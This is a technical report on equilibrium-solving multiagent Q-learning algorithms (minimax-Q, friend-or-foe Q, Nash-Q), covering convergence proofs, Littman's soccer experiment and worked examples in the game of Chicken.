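# Equilibrium solving in multiagent Q-learning: Nash-Q, friend-or-foe and correlated-Q, and the obstacles in deep reinforcement learning

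## Markov games, joint-action values and the game in each state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In Q-learning, a basic algorithm that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, the agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates from experience. Several algorithms published between 1994 and 2003 extend Q-learning to agents that share an environment but may have different rewards. In each situation, they treat the values in the agents' tables as the payoffs of a small one-shot game, solve the game for an equilibrium, and use the equilibrium payoffs to update the tables. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) introduced the first of these algorithms, minimax-Q. Friend-or-foe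 Q-learning, Nash-Q and correlated-Q followed. All were designed for small tables. Neural networks have since replaced tables in much of reinforcement learning, and repeatedly solving games while a network trains is harder.

### One learner, then two

Ordinary Q-learning takes place in a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent picks an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s'. The reward and the odds of each next state depend only on s and a. The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, the sum of future rewards in which a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, with the discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the agent changes one entry:

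Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s', b) − Q(s, a) ]

The number r + γ max_b Q(s', b) is the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards it.

The table converges to the optimal values under two conditions given in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k at the k-th visit meets the second condition, but the constant rate that practitioners commonly use does not. The proof relies on the maximum being a non-expansion, which means that taking it never widens the largest gap between two value tables. Computing the expected targets also multiplies by γ, which shrinks the gap, so repeating the operation drives every starting table to the same fixed point. If another operation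 replaces the maximum, the same argument applies only if that operation is also a non-expansion.

All of this presupposes that the odds of the next state stay put. Littman called the single-agent picture "solipsistic", because other agents can enter it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Suppose that two agents each run ordinary Q-learning and ignore one another. What agent 1 experiences as the chance of reaching s' after its own action a_1 is really an average over the behaviour of agent 2:

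Σ_{a_2} π_2(a_2 | s) · T(s' | s, a_1, a_2)

Here T gives the true transition probabilities and π_2(a_2 | s) is the probability that agent 2 plays a_2 in s. The convergence theorem no longer applies because agent 2 is also learning, so π_2 changes over time, and so does the quantity agent 1 is estimating.

Independent Q-learning can still do well, but it has no general guarantee of convergence. Albrecht and colleagues ran it on a grid task in which two agents collect two items, one of which both agents must lift together. The independent learners found the best joint behaviour, and learned faster than a single central learner choosing for both, because each explored 6 actions per state while the central learner had to explore 36. In 2010, Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised version with infinitesimal learning steps. It converges in some two-player, two-action games, but in others,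 such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can keep changing chaotically. Some independent learning rules do have guarantees in zero-sum games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) presents one, but describes progress on convergent independent rules as limited.

### The Markov game

The equilibrium-solving algorithms instead start from a model that explicitly includes the other agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced this model in 1953 as the stochastic game. Littman's paper used the name Markov game, and both names are still in use.

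A Markov game has n agents, a set of states, a set of actions A_i for each agent i, and a discount factor γ. At every step, all agents see the state s and simultaneously choose actions, which form a joint action a = (a_1, ..., a_n). The state and joint action determine each agent's expected reward R_i(s, a) and the probability T(s' | s, a) of each next state. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a one-shot game played repeatedly.

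A joint policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each joint action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend on the current state only, not on the time or on what happened earlier. Under a stationary joint policy, agent i's joint-action values and state values satisfy

Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) V_i(s')

V_i(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_i(s, a)

Indexing the values by the joint action removes part of the drift. The probabilities of each reward and next state after (s, a) no longer depend on the agents' policies in s, since a already records what every agent did. Other agents' policies still matter, but only through V_i(s'), the value of the next state to agent i. But indexing by joint action makes the table larger. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions in every state, and each further agent with six actions multiplies that number by six.

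For a fixed state s, the values Q_1(s, a), ..., Q_n(s, a) for every joint action a define a one-shot game, called the stage game at s. Littman proposed treating these values as immediate payoffs in a separate matrix game for each state. But they include future rewards, so a joint action that earns nothing now can have a high payoff because it leads to a good state. Because the values are estimates, the stage game at a given state keeps changing while the agents learn.

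Games differ in how the agents' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs in each cell sum to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all agents receive the same payoff. A general-sum game allows any relation between payoffs, and most of the difficulties with equilibrium solving arise in this class.

### Chicken, and why the maximum fails

The running example is a small general-sum game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or stay on course. Driver 1 picks the row (T to swerve, B to stay), and driver 2 picks the column (L to swerve, R to stay). Each cell gives driver 1's payoff first.

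| | L (swerve) | R (stay) |
|---|---|---|
| **T (swerve)** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **B (stay)** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose this is the stage game in the next state s', and each agent forms its target as in ordinary Q-learning, by taking the maximum of its own table. Agent 1's maximum is 7, at BL, and agent 2's is 7, at TR, but no joint action gives 7 to both. If each agent plays its own part of its favourite cell, agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays R, and both get 0. Using the maximum as a target assumes that the other agent will cooperate in reaching one's own favourite outcome. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) makes the same point with two cars at an intersection that can rush or yield. If both go for their own highest reward, they crash.

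Adding the rewards together and letting one learner choose for all the agents turns the game into a single-agent problem. This works in a common-interest game, where the agents already agree on what is best. In Chicken, the largest sum is 12, at TL, but neither driver would stick to it, because each can get 7 instead of 6 by staying on course while the other swerves. Albrecht and colleagues note that for some games, no way of merging the rewards into one number may lead to equilibrium policies. To learn behaviour that self-interested agents would keep to, the learner has to use all the tables together.

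### Equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses its actions independently according to its own probabilities, and no agent can gain by changing its probabilities while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one such equilibrium if the agents may randomise.

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. At TR, driver 1 gets 2 and would get 0 by switching to B, while driver 2 gets 7 and would get 6 by switching to L, so neither gains by switching. By symmetry, BL is also an equilibrium, with payoffs (7, 2). TL is not an equilibrium because either driver gains by staying on course, and BR is not because either gains by swerving. The third equilibrium is mixed. Let q be the probability that driver 2 swerves. Driver 1 then expects 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from T and 7q from B, and is willing to randomise only if the two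 are equal, which gives q = 2/3. The same calculation holds for driver 2, so both swerve with probability 2/3, each expects 7 · 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash with probability 1/9.

The definition for a whole Markov game is the same, with returns in place of payoffs, so in no state can an agent raise its expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. With discounting, a stationary equilibrium always exists. If the other agents' stationary policies are held fixed, agent i faces a Markov decision process, where a policy is optimal exactly when it plays only actions of highest value. A stationary joint policy π in which agents choose their actions independently is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game exactly when, in every state, its action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game built from π's own joint-action values. This equivalence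 explains the appeal of learning by solving stage games, but a learner starts with neither π nor its values and has to find both together.

Nash equilibrium makes the agents randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, drops that restriction. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a known distribution σ and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, told its part, gains by disobeying. For agent 1 in a two-player game, with stage-game payoffs Q_1, this means that for every recommended action a_1 and every alternative b_1,

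Σ_{a_2} σ(a_1, a_2) Q_1(a_1, a_2) ≥ Σ_{a_2} σ(a_1, a_2) Q_1(b_1, a_2)

and likewise for agent 2. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test, as the special case in which one's own recommendation carries no news about the other's.

In Chicken, the mediator could pick TL, TR and BL with probability 1/3 each. If driver 1 hears T, driver 2 is equally likely to have heard L or R, so obeying yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and staying on course yields 3.5. If driver 1 hears B, driver 2 will swerve, so obeying yields 7 and swerving yields 6. The same reasoning applies to driver 2. Each driver has an expected payoff of 5, which is higher than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and they never crash.

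A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. Each agent decides before hearing its part whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed action, and no agent gains by committing:

Σ_a σ(a) Q_1(a) ≥ Σ_a σ(a) Q_1(b_1, a_2) for every fixed action b_1

Every correlated equilibrium also satisfies the coarse condition. When each agent has only two actions, as in Chicken, the two conditions coincide, because committing to B changes the agent's action only when the recommendation would have been T. With three or more actions, the coarse condition can also allow distributions that recommend actions an agent would refuse on hearing them.

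### The shared update

Every rule in the family has the same skeleton. The agents are in state s, play the joint action a, receive rewards r_1, ..., r_n and arrive in s'. The learner then

1. takes the stage game at s', with payoffs Q_1(s'), ..., Q_n(s'), where Q_j(s') stands for agent j's values for all joint actions there;
2. computes a value for each agent, V_i(s') = f_i(Q_1(s'), ..., Q_n(s'));
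3. moves each Q_i(s, a) towards the target r_i + γV_i(s'):

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [ r_i + γV_i(s') ]

The rules differ only in f. With a single agent and f = max, the rule reduces to Q-learning. Minimax-Q uses the payoff that an agent can guarantee itself against the worst opponent. Hu and Wellman, in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003), use the payoff at a Nash equilibrium, and correlated-Q uses the payoff at a correlated equilibrium. Yang and Wang split f into two operations, one that finds a policy by solving the stage game and one that evaluates that policy. The split is useful because the learner usually also needs the policy to choose its next action, with some random exploration added.

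The idea of solving a game in each state predates Q-learning. Shapley's 1953 paper computed the values of two-player zero-sum games by sweeping over all states, building the matrix game in each and replacing the state's value with the value of that game. His procedure needs the rewards and transition probabilities in advance, whereas the learning rules use sampled steps instead. However, to keep a Q-table for every agent, a learner must see every agent's action and reward at each step. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't need to see the opponent's reward, which is the negative of its own.

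In general-sum games, f must also select an equilibrium. Suppose the stage game at s' is Chicken, agent 1 has just received a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. If f returns the value at BL, agent 1's target is 1 + 0.9 · 7 = 7.3. At the mixed equilibrium it is 5.2, and at TR it is 2.8. The same experience can therefore raise or lower the same entry, depending on which equilibrium the solver returns. If the two agents run separate solvers, agent 1 may learn from BL and agent 2 from TR. Each then expects 7 from s', but they will play B and R and get 0.

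Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, who proposed correlated-Q learning, multiply rewards by 1 − γ in their version of the update. This rescales every value by the same positive factor and does not change the equilibria. The rest of this report uses the form above, without the factor.

### Deep Q-learning

A table needs a separate entry for every state, which is impractical when the states are, for example, video game screens. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a value for each action. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015 and tested on 49 Atari games. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ by a gradient step that reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a; θ) and the target. Each step also changes the values of other states, including those used to compute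 the targets, and successive experiences are so similar that the network can overfit to the latest ones. A replay buffer reduces the second problem by storing past transitions (s, a, r, s') and supplying random batches of them for training. A target network reduces the first. It is a copy of the main network whose parameters θ⁻ change only at intervals or slowly, so the target r + γ max_b Q(s', b; θ⁻) doesn't move with every step. Neither method restores the convergence guarantee that holds for tables, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the absence of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case among the field's practical weaknesses. Using the shared update with a deep network means replacing the maximum over b with f, which requires solving a game for every transition in every batch.

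## Minimax-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning: rules with one well-defined value

In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice among equilibria does not affect the learning target. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself in such a game equals the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. This payoff is the value of the game, and the first player receives it at every Nash equilibrium. Minimax-Q uses this value as f. Friend-or-foe Q-learning extends this to general-sum games by treating every other agent as either a helper or an opponent.

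### Minimax-Q

The opponent's payoffs are the negatives of the agent's own, so minimax-Q needs only one table, Q(s, a, o), where a is the agent's action and o the opponent's. The value of a state is

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

where π ranges over all probability distributions on the agent's actions. This is the maximin value, the expected payoff of the mix whose worst case is best. The minimum only has to cover single actions, because an opponent who knows π gains nothing by randomising. Littman computed V(s) with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are the number v and the probabilities π(a):

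maximise v

subject to Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every o,

Σ_a π(a) = 1, and π(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

Each inequality requires π to earn at least v against one of the opponent's actions. The largest v that satisfies all of them is the value of the stage game. Take this small game, with the agent choosing the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | −1 |
| **Down** | −2 | 4 |

If the agent plays Up with probability p, it expects 5p − 2 against Left and 4 − 5p against Right. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller is highest where they meet, at p = 0.6, which gives v = 1. Always playing Up would guarantee only −1, and always playing Down only −2.

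The learner solves one linear program per step. After updating Q(s, a, o), it solves the stage game at s again and stores the resulting V(s) and π. The games at other states have not changed, so their stored values are still correct and the next target can use V(s') directly. Littman considered the computation required by a linear program in the innermost loop "somewhat problematic". Games with alternating turns, such as checkers and Go, do not need the linear program, because a player who can see the opponent's last move does not need to randomise, and max_a min_o Q(s, a, o) gives the value.

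### Why the values converge

The convergence of Q-learning depends on the maximum being a non-expansion. For a single agent, let Q and Q′ be two tables for the same state, and let δ be the largest absolute difference between matching entries. Every action b satisfies Q(b) ≤ Q′(b) + δ ≤ max Q′ + δ, so max Q ≤ max Q′ + δ. Swapping the tables gives max Q′ ≤ max Q + δ, so the two maxima differ by at most δ.

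The maximin needs one more step. Fix a mix π and an opponent's action o. The probabilities in π sum to 1, so

Σ_a π(a) Q(a, o) ≤ Σ_a π(a) Q′(a, o) + δ

The inequality still holds when we take the minimum over o on both sides, and then the maximum over π. The value of Q therefore exceeds the value of Q′ by at most δ. Swapping the tables again gives the same bound in the other direction, which completes the proof.

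The full backup replaces every entry with R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a, o) V(s'). If two tables differ by at most δ everywhere, their state values also differ by at most δ, and so do the averages of those values over next states. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γδ, so repeated sweeps converge as they do for a single agent. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps reduce the initial error at least tenfold.

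These sweeps appear in Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) and are now called value iteration. Shapley's games had no discount factor, but play stopped with positive probability at every step, which shrinks errors in the same way. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalls learning only after 1994 that this convergence result was older than the Markov decision process, which dates from 1957.

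A learner, however, cannot sweep the whole table. It updates one entry per step, using one sampled next state instead of the average over all of them. Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges under these conditions. Littman and Szepesvári proved it in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996) by separating the error due to sampling noise from the error due to wrong values in the table. If the targets used the correct values of the next states, each entry would be a running average of noisy samples with the right mean, and classical results show that such averages converge. The actual targets use the current table, which is wrong. But an update with learning rate α keeps a fraction 1 − α of the entry's old error and adds, apart from the noise, at most αγ times the largest error in the table. Since γ is below 1, the errors shrink to zero even though the learner updates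 entries one at a time, using outdated values for the next states.

The theorem requires rewards of finite variance and the same conditions on exploration and learning rates as Q-learning. It holds for any non-expansion f that doesn't depend on the unknown rewards or transition probabilities. The minimum, mean and median all qualify, but the Boltzmann-weighted average does not. This average, whose weights grow exponentially with the values, is a common smooth substitute for the maximum.

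The contraction argument also doesn't cover every faster way of solving the game. With a single agent, methods that alternate between roughly evaluating a policy and improving it are often much quicker than value iteration. Filar and Tolwinski published a version for zero-sum Markov games in 1991, with a proof of convergence, but Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) showed in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that this algorithm can loop forever even in small games. With two opposed players, an improvement for one is a loss for the other, so the values may not rise steadily as they do for one agent.

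### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player soccer game played on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, both players choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the game carries out their choices in random order. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point, after which the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player ends up with the ball. A defender who knows where a deterministic attacker will go can therefore block it indefinitely, so a good attacker has to randomise.

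Littman trained four policies for one million steps each, with random exploration on a fifth of the moves. Two used minimax-Q, one trained against a random player (MR) and the other against another minimax-Q learner (MM). The other two used ordinary Q-learning, whose table ignored the opponent's action, with one trained against a random player (QR) and the other against another Q-learner (QQ). Littman then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents: a random player, a hand-built deterministic player with simple scoring and blocking rules, and a "challenger" trained with Q-learning to beat that policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

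| Policy | Random player | Hand-built player | Its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MR** (minimax-Q, trained against random) | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| **MM** (minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q) | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| **QR** (Q-learning, trained against random) | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| **QQ** (Q-learning, trained against Q-learning) | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

Which algorithm did better against the hand-built player depended on the training opponent. Minimax-Q did better among the policies trained against a random player (48.1% to 26.1%), while Q-learning did better among those trained against another learner (76.3% for QQ to 53.7% for MM). Comparing only MM's 53.7% with QR's 26.1% would make minimax-Q look like the clear winner, but those two policies had different training opponents. Littman examined QQ and concluded that by luck it had learned a perfect defence against this one opponent.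 Each row describes a single trained policy, so luck of this kind could affect any of the figures.

The challenger results are more informative because minimax-Q is designed to maximize the worst-case outcome, not the score against a particular opponent. They give a rough measure of exploitability, which is how much an opponent who responds optimally can gain against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. Neither Q-learning policy won a game against its challenger. The minimax-Q policies won over a third of theirs, but an optimal policy would have won about half, so they had not converged. This may be partly because of the learning rate, which shrank by a constant factor at every step, from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Under that schedule, the sum of the rates can't exceed about 217,000, but the convergence theorem requires it to be infinite.

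Other researchers later asked why Littman froze the policies. An agent that keeps learning can drop an action once the opponent starts to exploit it, so it may not need to randomise. In the retrospective, Littman called the separation of training and testing awkward but still thought it reasonable to want a good fixed policy from training. Littman also accepted the more serious criticism that an uncooperative opponent can keep the learner away from much of the state space during training, and the learner may then play very badly when a test leads there. R-Max, a later algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, deals with this by building a model of the game and assuming the highest possible reward for anything it has not tried often enough. Its play is near-optimal in all but a polynomial number of steps, a guarantee that Littman considers much better than minimax-Q's.

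### Friends and foes

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, took the approach beyond zero-sum games. Each agent i has a label, friend or foe, for every other agent. The update assumes that friends act to maximise agent i's payoff and that foes act to minimise it. With two agents, friend-Q sets V_1(s) to the largest entry in agent 1's table for s, and foe-Q sets it to the maximin value. For a mixed group, let x be a joint action of agent i and its friends, and y a joint action of its foes. Then

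V_i(s) = max_π min_y Σ_x π(x) Q_i(s, x, y)

where π is a probability distribution over the joint actions x. This is the value of a zero-sum game between two teams. Without foes, the minimum disappears and the formula gives the joint maximum. Without friends, x is just agent i's own action. The linear program is the same as before, with one probability for each x and one inequality for each y. An agent with one friend and one foe, all with six actions, has 36 probabilities and 6 inequalities.

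The formula uses only agent i's own table, so the agent has to observe the others' actions but not their rewards, and its values do not depend on what the others are learning. The same non-expansion proof applies, so the values converge in every general-sum Markov game as long as the labels stay fixed and the agents keep trying every joint action. Nash-Q has a narrower guarantee, since Hu and Wellman proved its convergence only under conditions on the stage games that arise during learning, and the stage games in their own experiments violated those conditions.

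Agent i's table converges to what the agent could expect if its labels were true. This need not be an equilibrium value, but it is in two cases. Friend-Q is correct if some joint policy gives every agent its highest possible return, as in every common-interest game. Foe-Q is correct if the game has a saddle point, here meaning a Nash equilibrium at which no agent does worse if the others deviate. If agent 1 gets v at a saddle point, its strategy guarantees at least v whatever agent 2 does, so its maximin value is at least v. Agent 1 also cannot get more than v against agent 2's equilibrium strategy, so its maximin value is at most v. Every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a saddle point in this sense.

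Chicken has neither. Driver 1's friend value is 7, from staying on course while driver 2 swerves. Driver 1's foe value is 2, because swerving guarantees at least 2, while staying on course may yield 0 and mixing the two lowers the guarantee. Driver 2's values are the same by symmetry. Each value is a payoff that driver 1 gets at some Nash equilibrium, 7 at BL and 2 at TR, but no equilibrium gives both drivers 7 or both drivers 2.

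Two friend labels fail in the same way as the plain maximum. The tables give each driver a value of 7, but both stay on course and get 0. With two foe labels, the tables give each driver a value of 2. Both drivers swerve and get 6, but TL is not an equilibrium. The values (2, 2) do not match any correlated equilibrium either. A driver told to stay on course will obey only if the other driver is at least twice as likely to have been told to swerve as to stay. Since this holds for both drivers, the probability of a crash is at most 1/5. Every other cell has a total payoff of at least 9, so the drivers' expected total in a correlated equilibrium is at least 7.2, while the foe values total 4.

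More experience does not fix these errors. Two friend-Q drivers can crash a thousand times and correctly record a payoff of 0 for BR, but V stays at 7 because the maximum does not depend on that cell. The error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose driver 1 can either enter the Chicken state or take a safe exit worth 6, with the same discounting for both. A friend-Q driver enters and crashes. If the exit is worth only 3, a foe-Q driver takes it, although the mixed equilibrium of Chicken is worth about 4.67.

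Opposite labels do better here. If driver 1 labels driver 2 a friend and driver 2 labels driver 1 a foe, their values are 7 and 2. Driver 1 stays on course and driver 2 swerves, which is the equilibrium BL. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists friend-or-foe Q-learning among the first approaches to equilibrium selection. The labels select an equilibrium in this case only because someone chose two that happen to fit together.

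### Where the labels come from

A designer has to supply the labels because the algorithm does not learn them. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) calls the skill of telling friends from foes in raw data "poorly understood". Many relationships are also neither purely friendly nor purely hostile. In Chicken, for example, both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to swerve.

In the small game of Up and Down, a wrong label lowers the agent's payoff by 3, whichever way the mistake goes. If the opponent is a foe but the agent labels it a friend, the agent plays Down, hoping for 4. The foe answers with Left and the agent gets −2, when it could have guaranteed itself an average of 1. Now suppose that both agents receive the payoffs in the table, so they are true friends, but the row player labels its partner a foe. It plays Up with probability 0.6 and expects 1 whatever the partner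 does, although both could have had 4. The mistaken foe label still leaves the agent with its guaranteed average, which is an argument for foe-Q when the designer is unsure which label is right.

The 2017 paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment with the same contrast. An agent chooses between boxes after a friend or a foe has predicted its choice and secretly placed a reward in one of them. The friend puts the reward in the box it expects the agent to choose, so the agent should pick one box and stick with it. The foe puts it in the box the agent seems least likely to choose, so the agent has to randomise.

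Even correct friend labels don't always produce coordinated play. Suppose two people meet on a narrow path and each gets 10 if both step to their left or both to their right, and 0 otherwise. Friend-Q correctly finds a value of 10, but the table doesn't determine which side they should take. If each picks a side at random, they collide half the time.

Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, tested how much this matters in a grid game where two agents earn a shared reward when both reach their goals. The shortest route takes four steps, and there are 11 optimal equilibria. They ran each variant of friend-Q 100 times, for ten million steps each. Plain friend-Q, with agents exploring independently, learned an optimal policy in 62 runs. Giving the agents a shared rule for breaking ties between equally good joint actions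 reduced this to 49, a drop that chance could almost explain. When the agents also explored together by trying the least-tried joint action, all 100 runs succeeded.

Exploration thus mattered more than ties in this game. Bab and Brafman explain that early miscoordination made the agents explore somewhat more, and that later the estimated values of two optimal joint actions were rarely exactly equal. But their agents all started with the same values and saw the same rewards, so their tables were always identical. Wang and Sandholm point out that coordination is harder when agents receive separate noisy payoffs, since each may then estimate a different joint action to be best. In 2002 they published optimal adaptive learning, the first algorithm proved to reach an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any common-interest Markov game. Its agents sample from a memory of recent joint actions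 and settle on an optimal one that the others already seem to be playing. In Bab and Brafman's grid game, its basic version found an optimal policy in only 26 or 49 of 100 runs, depending on how the agents explored, because the guarantee applies in the limit and ten million steps were often not enough.

When agents' interests partly conflict, friend-or-foe Q-learning learns values that converge but offers no general way to find an equilibrium. Littman left general-sum games out of the 1994 paper, expecting to have something to say about them by the next deadline. In a retrospective 25 years later, Littman called the general-sum case "really really really subtle" and doubted whether it "can be meaningfully solved".

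## Nash-Q learning: the update, its convergence conditions and its critics

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced Nash-Q in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1998) to extend Littman's work on zero-sum games to general-sum games. Each agent estimates every agent's payoffs and assumes that in each state they will all play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In 2001 Littman published a simpler alternative, friend-or-foe Q-learning, which, unlike Nash-Q, must be told whether the other agents are friends or foes. Hu and Wellman's 2003 paper added experiments and a corrected convergence theorem for Nash-Q.

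### What each agent stores and does

In a game with n agents, a Nash-Q agent keeps n tables: one for its own joint-action values and one for its estimate of each other agent's values. All of them can start at zero. At each step the agent

1. chooses an action in s, either from an equilibrium of the stage game at s or at random, to explore;
2. observes every agent's action, every agent's reward r_1, ..., r_n and the next state s';
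3. computes a Nash equilibrium (π_1, ..., π_n) of the stage game at s';
4. moves the entry for (s, a) in each agent j's table towards the target r_j + γ Nash_j(s').

Here Nash_j(s') is agent j's expected payoff at the equilibrium found in step 3. For two agents, it is the sum of π_1(b_1) π_2(b_2) Q_j(s', b_1, b_2) over all joint actions (b_1, b_2).

Agents can keep copies of one another's Q-tables without exchanging them. The copies stay identical if the agents start with the same values, see the same actions and rewards, and use the same learning rates and solver. But each agent must see the others' rewards, which can rule the method out. A firm, for example, can often observe a rival's prices but not its profits.

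With n agents, |S| states and |A| actions per agent, each agent stores n|S||A|^n numbers. That is 648 numbers per state for three agents with six actions each, and 279,936 for six such agents.

### Solving the stage game

Finding the equilibrium in step 3 takes the most computation. For two players, the standard method is an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. It relies on the fact that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every action of either player is unused or is a best response to the other player's strategy.

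The algorithm starts from an artificial position in which neither player uses any action, so every action passes the test of being either unused or a best response. It then exempts one action from the test and increases that action's weight until some other action becomes a best response or drops out of use. If the exempt action now passes the test, the algorithm has found an equilibrium. Otherwise some action is both unused and a best response, and the algorithm can drop either condition. If the action has just become a best response, its player starts to use it. If it has just dropped out of use, the other player's strategy shifts so that the action is no longer a best response. Every position on the path has one way forward and one way back, so the path cannot loop. There are finitely many positions, so the path must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium.

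In Chicken, suppose the algorithm begins with driver 1's action T (swerve). Driver 2's best response to T is R (stay), so R gains weight next. Driver 1's best response to R is T, the exempt action, so the algorithm stops at TR. If it begins with B instead, driver 2's best response is L, driver 1's best response to L is B, and the algorithm stops at BL. Starting with either of driver 2's actions also leads to one of these two equilibria, so the algorithm never reaches the mixed one. Driver 1's value for the state is therefore 2 or 7, depending on which action the program picks first.

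The path that Lemke-Howson follows is unambiguous only if the game has no ties of a certain kind, such as two equally good responses to a single action. Games with such ties are called degenerate, and if the Q-tables start at zero, every game in them is degenerate at first. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, warn that degeneracy can cause Lemke-Howson to fail with an error during learning, and that calling it at every step can be slow. Tie-breaking rules can deal with degeneracy. Speed is harder to fix, because in some games the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of actions, and finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which is evidence that no method is fast on every game. Nash-Q needs a different solver for games with three or more players.

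### One update in Chicken

Suppose the two drivers have just played joint action a in state s, each received a reward of 1, and the stage game at the next state s' is Chicken. Both drivers' Q-values for (s, a) are currently 5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the learning rate α is 0.5. Each cell below lists driver 1's value first.

| Equilibrium used at s' | Payoffs at s' | Targets | New entries for (s, a) |
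|---|---|---|---|
| **BL** | 7, 2 | 7.3, 2.8 | 6.15, 3.9 |
| **Mixed** | 4.67, 4.67 | 5.2, 5.2 | 5.1, 5.1 |
| **TR** | 2, 7 | 2.8, 7.3 | 3.9, 6.15 |

If driver 1's solver returns BL and driver 2's returns TR, they update their tables with different values. Driver 1 records 6.15 for itself and 3.9 for driver 2, while driver 2 records 3.9 for driver 1 and 6.15 for itself. Their tables no longer match, so the next time they reach s they will be solving different games. Even if they then adopted a common selection rule, it could give them different answers.

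Hu and Wellman saw part of this problem from the start. In their 1998 paper, they recommended the algorithm for games with a unique Nash equilibrium and advised combining it with other learning techniques for games with several.

### The convergence theorem

In the 2003 version, Hu and Wellman prove that the tables converge to the joint-action values of a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game if Q-learning's usual requirements for exploration and learning rates hold and the stage games meet one further condition. Either every stage game that arises during learning must have a global optimum, which is best for every agent at once, or every one must have a saddle point, where the others' deviations never hurt an agent. The updates must also use the payoffs of that global optimum or saddle point throughout. Friend-or-foe Q-learning relies on the same two special cases.

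The global-optimum condition makes the solving step a non-expansion. At a global optimum, each agent's payoff is the largest entry in its own table, so the proof that the ordinary maximum is a non-expansion applies unchanged.

For saddle points, take two stage games Q and Q′ whose entries differ by at most δ. Let (π_1, π_2) be a saddle point of Q and (ρ_1, ρ_2) a saddle point of Q′, and write Q_1(π_1, π_2) for agent 1's expected payoff. Then

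Q_1(π_1, π_2) ≤ Q_1(π_1, ρ_2) ≤ Q′_1(π_1, ρ_2) + δ ≤ Q′_1(ρ_1, ρ_2) + δ

The first inequality holds because agent 1 does not lose when agent 2 deviates from a saddle point. The second holds because switching from one Q-table to the other changes the value by at most δ, and the last holds because ρ_1 is a best response to ρ_2 in Q′. Exchanging the two games gives the same bound in the other direction. An ordinary Nash equilibrium guarantees only the last inequality.

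Without the condition, a tiny change in one agent's table can cause a large change in another agent's target. Consider this stage game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 + δ |

For δ near zero, TL and BR are both equilibria. Suppose the solver chooses the one with the higher total payoff. The totals are 3 and 3 + δ, so the solver returns TL when δ is slightly negative and BR when it is slightly positive. As δ crosses zero, player 1's value drops from 2 to 1, although player 1's own table has not changed. Neither equilibrium is a global optimum, because each player prefers a different one, and neither is a saddle point, because a player gets 0 if the other deviates.

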